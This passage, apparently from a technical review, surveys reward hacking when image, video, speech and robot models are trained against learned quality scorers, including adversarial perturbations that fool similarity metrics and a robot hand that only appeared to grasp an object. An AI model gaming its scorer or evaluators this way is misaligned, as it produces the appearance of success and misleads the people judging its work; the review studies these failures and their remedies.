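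A high average correlation can hide such mistakes. Suppose a database has 1,000 rated images, ten of which share an unusual fault. If a metric ranks the other 990 perfectly but places those ten at random, its rank correlation with the ratings will be about 0.99. If the database contains no images with that fault, the correlation will be 1. Duanmu and colleagues note that even large rating studies cover at most a few thousand images, made from a few dozen photographs, so they will lack many kinds of fault.

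A single pair of images can reveal a flaw that a metric's average performance hides. Wang and Ma show two photographs that clearly differ in quality but get nearly the same score from a metric called deepIQA, and they trace the failure to how deepIQA handles blur. The example disproves any claim that deepIQA judges blur as people do, and shows deepIQA's developers what to work on. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, so someone who only wants to sort ordinary holiday photographs may reasonably care more about average performance. But even a rare flaw matters to someone who trains a system to raise the score, because training can make the system produce the misjudged images often.

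### Eleven metrics as training targets

Ding and colleagues tested directly whether metrics that agree with human ratings also make good training targets. They first checked 17 metrics by starting from random noise or a compressed photograph and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to reduce the distance from the original image, as measured by each metric. All 17 scores improved greatly. Some metrics led back to the original, but many produced an image that looked worse than the starting point.

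A metric's scores can differ from human ratings when the metric discards information that people use. For example, GMSD measures how unevenly errors are spread across an image, so an image with equally severe errors everywhere gets a perfect score.

The researchers kept 11 metrics, including mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel errors. They used each metric to train one network for each of four tasks, making 44 networks in all: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. In 43 cases, the network trained on a metric scored best on that metric, so the training had worked. Then 25 people compared the results in pairs, with the original image in view and no time limit.

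For removing noise, people preferred the networks trained on MAE and on MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several sizes. LPIPS and DISTS were best for the other three tasks. Many of the more elaborate metrics did worse than MAE.

A metric's agreement with people's ratings was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a training target. Of the ten metrics the researchers report, VSI had the highest correlation with ratings (0.89) on TID2013, a standard database of 3,000 damaged photographs. But networks trained on it produced ringing, or ripples beside sharp edges. LPIPS had the second-lowest correlation (0.67), yet it was among the two best training targets for three of the four tasks. MS-SSIM predicts ratings much better than MAE, but people did not significantly prefer networks trained on MS-SSIM to those trained on MAE for any task.

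This is probably because TID2013 contains familiar kinds of damage, while training produces new kinds that score well. Different metrics led to different faults, such as white dots, excessive contrast or blur. DISTS, which did well as a training target, also agreed best with people on eight of nine databases of restored, rendered or synthetic images, so ratings may predict usefulness better when they cover the kind of images that training will produce. But LPIPS was unremarkable on several of these databases, so this is not the whole explanation. The four researchers had also designed DISTS themselves, although the people who compared the images did not know the purpose of the study.

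Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, ran a similar test on eight no-reference metrics, using each to guide a program that improves flawed photographs. LIQE agreed best with human ratings and was also the best guide, but the metric ranked second for agreement was sixth as a guide, and the one ranked seventh was fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.62, which could be due to chance with only eight metrics.

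A metric's usefulness also depends partly on what else limits the search for a higher score. When Zhang and colleagues changed pixels directly to raise LIQE's score, they got distorted textures and colours. LIQE was a good guide only when they made the changes through an image generator, which kept the results closer to natural photographs, and also penalised large departures from the input. The same problem arises when developers train generators to score well on models of human taste.

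### Sharpening a video to raise its score

People can also find flaws in a metric without training anything. Netflix developed VMAF to predict how viewers would rate a compressed video. It combines several simpler measurements into a score from 0 to 100, using a model fitted to viewers' ratings. One of these measurements, VIF, can be higher for an altered image than for a perfect copy. In Duanmu's example, a perfect copy has a VIF of 1 and a copy with stretched contrast has a VIF of 1.115. Ding and colleagues found that networks trained on VIF exaggerated contrast, which usually made the images look much worse.

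VMAF has a similar weakness. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) reports that mild sharpening raised the VMAF scores of several videos. In one, the frames before and after sharpening look the same and have similar SSIM scores, but the sharpened version gets a higher VMAF score. A company could therefore make its compression program look better than a rival's by sharpening the video first.

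Netflix responded in 2020 with a second version, VMAF NEG, short for "no enhancement gain". It limits how much a video's score can rise from having more contrast or sharper detail than the original. Netflix kept the ordinary version because sharpening sometimes does improve a picture, but NEG is recommended for comparing compression programs.

NEG made cheating harder but did not stop it. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) reports that a method that increases local contrast raised ordinary VMAF by 63 percent. Sharpening videos and adjusting their brightness raised NEG by 5.9 percent on average over 22 videos, and by 23.6 percent in the worst case. Viewers mostly found that the videos with higher VMAF scores looked the same or worse.

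A rise in one metric is therefore suspect when a differently built metric does not rise too. Looking for such disagreements is an easy way to choose which videos people should check, but it will miss changes that both metrics score wrongly.

### Small computed changes, and metrics that resist them

An adversarial perturbation too faint for people to notice can reverse which of two images a neural network metric rates as closer to a reference. Ghazanfari and colleagues did this to DreamSim on NIGHTS, altering only the reference image. They limited the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, DreamSim's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 46.3 percent. With a limit of 2, it fell to 0.9 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. For a colour image 224 pixels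 square, a common input size for these networks, a limit of 2 allows an average change of about 1.3 steps out of 255 per value.

Their remedy, LipSim, is a metric with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a new network to imitate DreamSim, but built it so that its features can never change by more than the image does. A small change to the image can then have only a small effect on the distance. For each choice between two candidate images, they can calculate how large a change must be before it could reverse the result:

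safe size = (difference between the two distances) / (distance between the candidates' features)

Suppose the reference image is 0.3 from one candidate and 0.5 from the other, and the candidates' features are 0.8 apart. The safe size is then (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.25. No smaller change to the reference image can reverse the choice, even one designed to do so.

The guarantee reduces accuracy: LipSim matched people's judgments on 85.6 percent of unaltered cases, about ten points fewer than DreamSim. Under the attack with a limit of 2, it still matched them on 72.2 percent. Training LipSim to leave a larger gap between the two distances lowered its accuracy on unaltered cases to 82.9 percent, but raised the share of cases both correct and guaranteed against changes of size 0.14 from 62.9 to 66.4 percent.

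LipSim seems to withstand much more in practice than its guarantee covers. For the more accurate version, the researchers could guarantee only 11 percent of cases against changes of size 0.42, but 83 percent were still correct under their attack, which allowed changes of up to 0.5. The true resistance lies between these figures, because the guarantee is cautious and a better attack may exist.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, built a metric that lacks LipSim's guarantee but is more accurate. They used adversarial training to make CLIP produce nearly the same features for a perturbed image as for the original, then trained it further on the human choices in NIGHTS. The metric matched people's choices in 95.3 percent of unaltered cases, about a point below DreamSim. When an attacker could change every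 colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, it still matched them in 85.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent for DreamSim and 32.8 percent for the most resistant version of LipSim.

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, but here it improved agreement with people. Without any training on NIGHTS, the adversarially trained CLIP matched people's judgments in 90.6 percent of cases, compared with 87.2 percent for the original. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses faint patterns that people do not notice and leaves features that people do use, such as shape. If they are right, a network's resistance to tiny changes and its agreement with people are partly linked.

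The benefit carried over to a practical task, detecting sexual images by their similarity to labelled examples. Attackers have a reason to disguise such images. With changes of up to 8 steps, DreamSim's detection rate fell from 95.6 to 5.4 percent, while the adversarially trained CLIP, without further training on NIGHTS, fell from 92.2 to 75 percent. Further training on NIGHTS lowered CLIP's detection rate on unaltered images to 85 percent, so fitting the metric more closely to one set of human choices made it worse at this task.

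On BAPPS, even the best adversarially trained metric was right only 30.2 percent of the time under attack, compared with about 75 percent on unaltered patches. The two versions of a patch often differ only slightly, so a small change is enough to reverse the metric's choice. These metrics are therefore most vulnerable to attack when the quality differences are subtle, which is also when people find them hardest to judge.

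## Training image, sound and video generators against learned scorers

An image generator has no original image to match, so during training only the scorer and any limits the developer adds determine which images count as better.

### Four ways to train one image generator

Hong and colleagues studied this with Janus-Pro, an openly available image generator. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies of it for about 3,000 steps, each against a different target. The first target was HPS, a forerunner of HPSv3 that imitates people's choices between images. The second was an object detector that looked for the things named in the prompt, and the third was a vision-language model that judged whether the picture matched the prompt. The fourth combined HPS and the detector. Throughout training, they tracked eight scorers, most of which were not used as targets.

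Each copy improved on its own scorer and on similar ones, but usually got worse on the others. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. This copy's scores collapsed shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching scorer improved prompt matching but lowered the scores for beauty.

The images changed in ways that fit these numbers. The copy trained on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. The copies trained on the detector or the prompt-matching scorer produced bare scenes with the requested object in the middle, presumably because an object is easiest to detect with little else in the picture. Every copy produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier improvements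 but did not remove the strong colours or the distortions.

HPS seems to reward strong colours, so training adds more of them. Distortions could increase without being rewarded, because no scorer penalises them. To check whether scorers penalise distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images generated from the same prompt, one that people judged clean and one they judged faulty. They measured each scorer's accuracy by how often it gave the clean image the higher score, counting a tie as half right.

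| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-matching scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Added artifact scorer | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

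With 202 pairs, a scorer that picks at random will usually be right between 43 and 57 percent of the time. HPS and DeQA are within that range, so there is no sign that they detect the faults. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are below it, so they tended to score the faulty image higher. Something else about the image, such as richer colours, may have raised its score, but training on these scorers would still favour faulty images. The detector usually gave both images the same score, and when the scores differed, it was right 46 times out of 59. Training on it would rarely reward or discourage a distortion.

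### Adding a scorer for artifacts

The scorer in the last row is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they ask whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible answers:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The researchers tuned only the question and left the model unchanged. A program found labelled images that the model had misjudged, had a language model review the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best fitted the labels. Their example of a finished question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism.

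They tuned the question on about 200 labelled images but do not say whether these were separate from the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlapped, the 80 percent figure is probably too high, though perhaps only slightly, because a few sentences of instructions cannot hold details of many images.

Vision-language models, not people, graded the final results. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rated the realism of images from the larger version of Janus-Pro at 0.55 before training, 0.47 after training on HPS, and 0.66 after training on HPS and the artifact scorer together. For the smaller version, the figures were 0.36, 0.45 and 0.58. Adding the artifact scorer improved the ratings in both cases, but HPS alone also improved the smaller model's rating. That improvement fits poorly with Hong and colleagues' stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires true quality to fall. The artifact scorer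 and GPT-4o are similar kinds of model and may overlook the same faults, so a comparison by people would have been much stronger evidence.

### Strong colours and the "AI look"

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 12 expert evaluators compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training on PickScore. The evaluators judged the trained model's images to be lower in quality, which the researchers defined as coherent structure and freedom from distortions.

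Some of these researchers work at ByteDance, which develops image generators. They report that PickScore, HPS and other scorers built on CLIP are biased towards over-saturated colours, and that many high-quality reference images received low scores. A generator trained on such a scorer will tend to produce stronger colours than people would choose after a careful look. This may help explain the "AI look", the glossy, over-coloured style that makes many generated pictures easy to recognise, though the researchers do not use that term.

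The bias could come from the scorer or from the raters. Crowd workers are more likely than experts to choose by colour and style, so a scorer that favours strong colours may be imitating them correctly. In that case, training the scorer to imitate their quick choices more accurately would not remove the bias.

### Lettering that takes over the picture

Scorers that check facts can cause similar trouble. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the image generator FLUX.1-dev on prompts that ask for written words, such as a billboard announcing a petrol station. A text-reading program scored the images on whether the words were correct. Training with Flow-GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.87 and eventually to 0.95.

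The letters also grew until they dominated the picture. In one example, a map became a giant banner with no map features left. This may have happened because the program gave large, upright letters higher scores. In another example, they scored 1.0, while slanted lettering that people could read correctly scored only 0.50 because the program had trouble with the angle.

Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four images: one from the original generator, two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training, and one from a generator trained with their own method, GDRO. The original won 33 percent of the votes for overall quality, and the Flow-GRPO version with a score of 0.95 won 8 percent. In the votes on text accuracy, 83 percent rated the trained versions as tied. The last rise in score, from 0.87 to 0.95, therefore made the images much worse overall and improved the text so little that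 people could hardly see the difference.

GDRO learns from images generated in advance and includes a term that keeps the generator likely to produce the best image in each group. The GDRO version and the Flow-GRPO version both scored 0.87, but the GDRO version won 34 percent of the quality votes and the Flow-GRPO version won 18 percent. So the damage depends on how a generator is trained as well as on the score it reaches.

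The researchers also propose a corrected score, which uses u, the average of three quality ratings from UnifiedReward:

corrected score = text score × (u − 3) + 0.2

This measure rises early in Flow-GRPO training and later falls, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it is a weak substitute for asking people. It scores the most heavily trained version at 0.48 and the original at 0.45, although people chose the original four times as often for quality.

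### How seldom scorers agree

A developer might trust an improvement more if several scorers confirmed it. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) measured how often this happens. The image generators they studied start from random noise, and some noise leads to better pictures. Kim and Mills trained small networks to predict which of 100 noise samples would give the image with the highest HPSv2 score, then compared that image with one from unselected noise. For 100 prompts, they counted how often four preference scorers rated the selected image higher.

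All four scorers scored the image as improved on only 12 to 16 prompts, depending on the network. If their scores had been unrelated, we would expect this on about 5 to 9. The selection barely worked, which makes the low agreement less worrying. Even HPSv2, the scorer that the selection targeted, scored the selected image higher on just 52 to 58 prompts, so there may often have been no real improvement to detect. Kim and Mills trained no generator and had no people rate the images, so the result does not show which scorer was right.

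The same thing happens after training, when the differences are larger. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPS alone. The trained model's image scored higher on HPS for 88 percent of prompts, but it scored higher on all four scorers they used for only 8 percent.

### Proposed causes

Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on developers who set one target score for every prompt. The best score a picture can reach without exploiting the scorer varies a lot between prompts. Suppose that limit is 0.6 for a plain grey wall and 0.9 for a street festival. If the target is 0.9 for both, training will keep changing the picture of the wall after it is as good as it can be, and the only way to raise its score may be to add colours that nobody asked for.

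This explanation is reasonable for some training methods, but it can't be complete. Flow-GRPO needs no common target because it only compares images made for the same prompt, yet the lettering still came to dominate the images.

The other cause Ba and colleagues propose is weak scorers. They suggest that less accurate scorers allow more shortcuts. On two sets of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60 percent of the time, HPS 73 percent, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, about 88 percent. One of the two sets comes from Ba and colleagues' own earlier work, which may inflate the newer scorers' results.

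Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to the training itself. They study FlowDPO, a method that uses pairs of images to train a generator to get better at reproducing the preferred image and worse at reproducing the rejected one. The generator can get worse at reproducing an image in many ways, and some of them move its output away from anything that looks like a picture.

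They demonstrated this with a toy generator whose outputs should lie on a curved surface. After FlowDPO training with a weak restraint, 92 percent of the outputs were in the preferred region, but none were on the surface. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on pairs chosen for correct text, its text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, but its HPSv3 score fell from 8.7 to 6.8 and its score for showing the right objects fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

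The paper's subtitle calls this drift "a root cause" of reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The mathematical result only gives a condition under which drift will occur. Drift is a good explanation for merged bodies and bent rackets, because no photograph contains them. It is a less convincing explanation for giant lettering or bare scenes, which could appear in real pictures but aren't what the user wanted. Those seem to come from a scorer that measures the wrong thing, and a generator could produce them without drifting far.

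### Penalties, mixtures and scorers that keep learning

The usual remedy is the penalty for drifting from the original model. The developer multiplies this penalty by a chosen strength, β. If β is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if β is too large, the generator hardly learns.

The right penalty strength seems to depend on the task. Wang and colleagues found that a β of 12 worked well for lettering, while 6 led to collapse. For prompts about the number, colour and position of objects, 6 worked better than 12, perhaps because moving objects requires larger changes than correcting letters. Mao and colleagues found that adding a penalty kept only about an eighth of the gain in PickScore and two thirds of the gain in text accuracy, and the images still looked worse than with their own method. Han and colleagues had better results with a penalty. Their text score reached 0.92 and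 HPSv3 stayed almost where it had started, although image quality still dropped noticeably.

Han and colleagues also tried training only on the preferred images. This raised the text score less, to 0.74, but gave the best results on all three scores that didn't measure text. Their own method adds a similar anchor to FlowDPO and falls between the two, with a text score of 0.87. People generally preferred the visual quality of its images to that of images from other methods, but the comparison covered only 30 prompts.

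Using several scorers helps when one penalizes a fault that another rewards. It helps little with distorted limbs if none of the scorers detects them. Ba and colleagues tried four fixed mixtures, and the best improved all four scores on only 13 percent of prompts. Their method sets separate targets for each prompt, based on the best images the generator has already produced for it, and drops any scorer that a vision-language model identifies as rewarding damaged images. This raised the figure to 17 percent.

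People preferred this method's images to the original model's in 76 percent of comparisons, to those from one fixed mixture in 80 percent, and to those from a model trained on HP alone in 61 percent. All the reported percentages match fractions of 93, so each is probably based on about 93 judgments. The mixture seems to have been no better than no training, while training on one accurate scorer probably helped. A developer with a good scorer may gain little by adding weaker ones.

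Another approach is to keep correcting the scorer during training. Mao and colleagues gave the scorer a set of high-quality reference images. Whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than the references, the researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and trained the scorer to tell the two groups apart. They call this an adversarial reward because the generator and the scorer compete, but unlike adversarial training, it does not involve perturbed inputs.

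With PickScore as the starting scorer, this method scored almost as high as ordinary training (22.78 compared with 22.82, from a start of 21.70), and the evaluators preferred its image quality in 70 percent of comparisons. But they still rated its image quality below the original model's, so the correction had not removed all of PickScore's bias. Replacing PickScore with a scorer built on the DINO network improved quality, beauty and prompt matching together.

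The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so some of the improvement may come from copying a better model. A generator trained this way will also learn any recurring features of the references. When the researchers used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime.

### A scorer whose gains people confirmed

Training against a scorer doesn't always make images worse. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, most of whom work on image generation at Alibaba, trained a generator on their own scorer for 10,000 steps. Professional annotators then compared its images with the starting model's on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The net preference for the trained model was 41.3 percent, calculated as:

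(times better − times worse) / all comparisons

If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for example, annotators preferred the trained model in 61 percent of them and the starting model in 19 percent. With 400 prompts, a difference this large cannot be due to chance.

The most obvious difference from the earlier studies is how people judged the images. HPS and PickScore learned from choices between whole images, whereas Alibaba's annotators gave each image separate grades for prompt matching, realism, beauty and physical plausibility, on a scale with half-point steps. A malformed hand therefore lowered a particular grade, even if the picture was beautiful. Annotators had 15 to 20 example images for each of the scale's main levels. They then compared images for the same prompt to refine their grades, and other staff checked the results.

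Jin and colleagues trained their scorer to match the gap between the human grades, so a slightly better image should score only slightly higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, training can keep widening the gap between the scores of a preferred image and a rejected one. A large vision-language model learned to reason about each image before grading it, and a smaller one then learned to predict those grades directly. On the company's own test set, the smaller model ranked pairs of images as people did 88.6 percent of the time.

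We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, because Jin and colleagues did not train the same generator on an older scorer for comparison. A gentler training method probably wasn't the reason, because they adjusted the generator by following the scorer's gradients directly. Hong and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected that this makes reward hacking easier.

The net preference could still hide faults, because the published result does not break it down by type of fault. But the result shows that a scorer can guide a generator for thousands of steps towards images that people like better. This scorer learned from slow, itemised and checked judgments, so its success is little evidence of what a scorer trained on two-second clicks could achieve.

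### Speech trained on predicted opinion scores

Speech developers train generators against networks that predict the mean opinion score, the average rating listeners would give. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a speech generator to score higher on UTMOS, a predictor trained on ratings collected for a 2022 competition. Listeners' ratings of a voice depend on the other voices in the test, so such a predictor may judge new voices on a scale that suited older ones.

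Predictors may also be least reliable for the best voices. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) cites research on translation, image restoration and language-model judges in which metrics became less valid as outputs approached human quality.

A speech generator can raise its predicted opinion score by sounding pleasant while getting words wrong. The speech system TTS-1 therefore used three rewards in training: the predicted opinion score DNSMOS, the share of words a speech recogniser got right, and similarity to the intended speaker's voice. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) found that training on each reward separately improved that measure, and training on all three together improved all of them. This shows that the training worked, but success was measured with the same scores used as rewards.

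*Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) went further and asked listeners. Its model cleans up noisy recordings and trains on a sum in which WER is the word error rate, the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong:

reward = DNSMOS + (1 − WER) + UTMOS

Listeners preferred the version trained on this sum to versions trained on any one of the three, so the evidence for mixing scorers is better in speech than in images, probably because the three measures check different things. The balance between them still matters, because DNSMOS runs from 1 to 5 while the word term normally stays between 0 and 1. If a clip gets another 20 percent of its words wrong, it loses only 0.2, and a rise of 0.3 in DNSMOS more than offsets that. TTS-1's developers avoided part of this problem by rescaling DNSMOS to between 0 and 1 before adding weights.

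### Video that stops moving

Video generators trained on learned scorers tend to produce clips with less and less movement. Researchers often track this with Dynamic Degree, the share of test clips that contain substantial motion. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), Dynamic Degree fell from 54 percent to 3 percent after training on VideoAlign, a video scorer that includes a grade for motion quality. Using HPSv3 in place of VideoAlign's visual grade raised the benchmark's overall score from 71 to 80, but Dynamic Degree was still only 6 percent, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the loss of motion.

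A video generator can easily score well by producing nearly still clips, because their frames are sharp, nothing changes shape, and there are few chances for a visible mistake. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) finds that existing scorers tend to rate sharp, stable clips higher, which discourages movement.

In this case the error seems to come more from the scorers than from the people they imitate. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) compared scorers with the majority human judgment on 100 pairs of clips, most of which included a version with suppressed or faked motion. One scorer's grade for motion quality agreed with people only 23 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A new scorer that also received information about the changes between frames agreed 87 percent of the time. Training a video editor on the ordinary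 scores cut its motion by 61 percent, while training on the new scorer's grades kept motion close to its original level.

Limiting drift from the original model slows the decline but may not stop it. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained only on a fixed scorer began to produce blurred clips around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. When the researchers continued its ordinary training alongside the scorer-based training, it lasted much longer, but Dynamic Degree still fell from 68 to 28 percent over 1,000 steps as the reward rose. Halfway through, generated clips scored 0.75 and real ones 0.55. Mao and colleagues also treat higher scores for generated images than for real ones as a warning sign, and it is easy to check.

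Another option is to reward movement directly. In the velocity-matching study, adding a reward for how far things move between frames raised Dynamic Degree to 75 percent, higher than before training. But Dynamic Degree also depends on measured movement between frames, so the generator was partly tested on what it was trained to increase. A shaking camera would raise both measures. *GraftOOD* (2026) found that a similar reward reduced the loss of motion but didn't prevent it. Adding example clips from other companies' generators raised Dynamic Degree from 5 to 44 percent but lowered the HPSv3 score. The paper cautions that more motion is not necessarily better motion.

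None of these figures measures whether the remaining motion obeys physics. The survey lists physical plausibility as a weakness of current scorers, and one reason is that most of them give a whole clip a single score. If a cup passes through a table for a quarter of a second, a low rating for the clip gives the scorer no information about which moment was wrong.

Generated human movement can instead contain too much of the requested action. *EasyTune* (2026) describes a model asked to animate a person who stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it down. After too much training against a scorer that rates how well the movement matches the description, the figure may lift its foot over and over, presumably because the prompt mentions lifting a foot and each repetition raises the score. The researchers recommend penalizing drift and stopping soon after the score levels off, because further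 training can then damage the movement for little gain in score.

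## Training robots on scores given to video of their movements

Developers can train a robot much as they train an image generator, using scores from a trained model. The robot attempts a task, the model scores a video of the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more common. Much of this research uses simulators, programs that compute how a robot and the objects around it move. A simulator records exactly where each object ended up, so researchers can check the scores against what actually happened, which they can't do with scores for a portrait.

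### A backflip learned from 900 choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or define. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to a backflip. Contractors who judged clips for the paper's other tasks took three to five seconds per pair on average.

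Christiano and colleagues trained a scorer on these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, treating a clip's score as the sum of the scores of its moments. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The model therefore never assigns any choice a probability above 95 percent, which limits how much a careless click can affect the scorer.

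Hopper practised to get higher scores from the scorer while the person kept judging new clips, mainly pairs that several copies of the scorer rated differently. After about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewards backflips, and the robot trained on it flipped much less elegantly. They judged the elegance themselves, so this is weak evidence that choices work better than formulas. But it does show that a person can teach a robot to backflip through choices, without having to define the movement.

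The person had to keep judging throughout training. In tests with computer-generated choices, Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the choices at the start, when the clips showed only unskilled behaviour, and the scorer learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, for example, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long.

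### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Another robot in this research was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Training favours whatever people approve of, and putting a hand in front of an object is probably easier than picking it up. The robot could learn this without intending to deceive anyone, although OpenAI describes it as tricking the evaluators.

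Everyone watched from the same angle, so neither a better scorer nor more evaluators would have prevented the problem. The researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Scorers that replace the human judge

Watching every attempt takes people a lot of time, so researchers have built scorers meant to work for many robots and tasks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models to grade a video against an instruction, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for a perfect result. Most of the available videos showed successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by cutting some videos off early and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot.

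On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 grades on average. Lee and colleagues used it to train a real robot arm. The arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 percent, compared with 90 percent when a person judged each attempt. Its success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 percent, compared with 75 percent with a human judge. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the differences between RoboReward and the human judge could be due to chance.

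Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a rival scorer on more than a million videos. For successful demonstrations, they assumed that progress rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Progress in failed attempts follows no such simple pattern, so Robometer learned from automatically constructed comparisons. In these comparisons, a success ranks above a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction ranks above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards ranks above the same video partly rewound. Robometer and RoboReward are scorers in a looser sense than the ones for images, because people rated only a small part of their training data.

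In one test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate from 20 to 85 percent, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55 percent. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to RoboReward often giving top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object, though Robometer has a similar weakness.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure if the attempt did not succeed and the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. They took these measurements from the simulator, while the scorers received only eight frames of video and the instruction.

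Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. The researchers then tested the robot from 512 fixed starting conditions. Before training, it succeeded 17.2 percent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 percent of the time. These rates changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Training signal | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
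| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The figures are averages over five runs for Robometer and the simulator's measurement, and over three runs for the others. The small rise in wrong-drawer failures in the last row is well within the margin of error, so training on the true signal improved success without measurably increasing those failures. The robot, task and training method were the same in every row, so the difference in results must come from the scores.

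Luo and colleagues then tested three of the Robometer-trained controllers on a real arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The controllers opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of 120 trials before training and 24.2 percent after it. Controllers trained on the simulator's measurement did so in 10 percent. The 14-point difference between the two kinds of training has a margin of error from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Success also rose after Robometer training, from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, but that could be due to chance.

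A person watching these videos would see at once which drawer had opened, but the scorers failed to detect this. In the grasping experiment, by contrast, the people were wrong and the scorer may have imitated them well.

### Why the usual checks passed

Before trusting a scorer, developers usually check that it gives successes higher scores than failures. Robometer passed this check, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the untrained robot's attempts. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

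The overall figure hides this because it is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the robot's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or about 17 percent. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily recognised these, with an AUROC of 0.914. Weighting each figure by its share of the failures gives the overall one:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76. A developer could easily accept that figure without suspecting that Robometer scored these failures higher than successes.

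To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. Image scorers have a similar weakness with captions that name the same things in different arrangements.

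The other usual check is whether success rises during training, and it did. In a second set of Robometer runs, starting from a different controller, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among attempts that had failed before training without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Hardly any successes were lost on balance, so a developer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

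### How training multiplies each outcome

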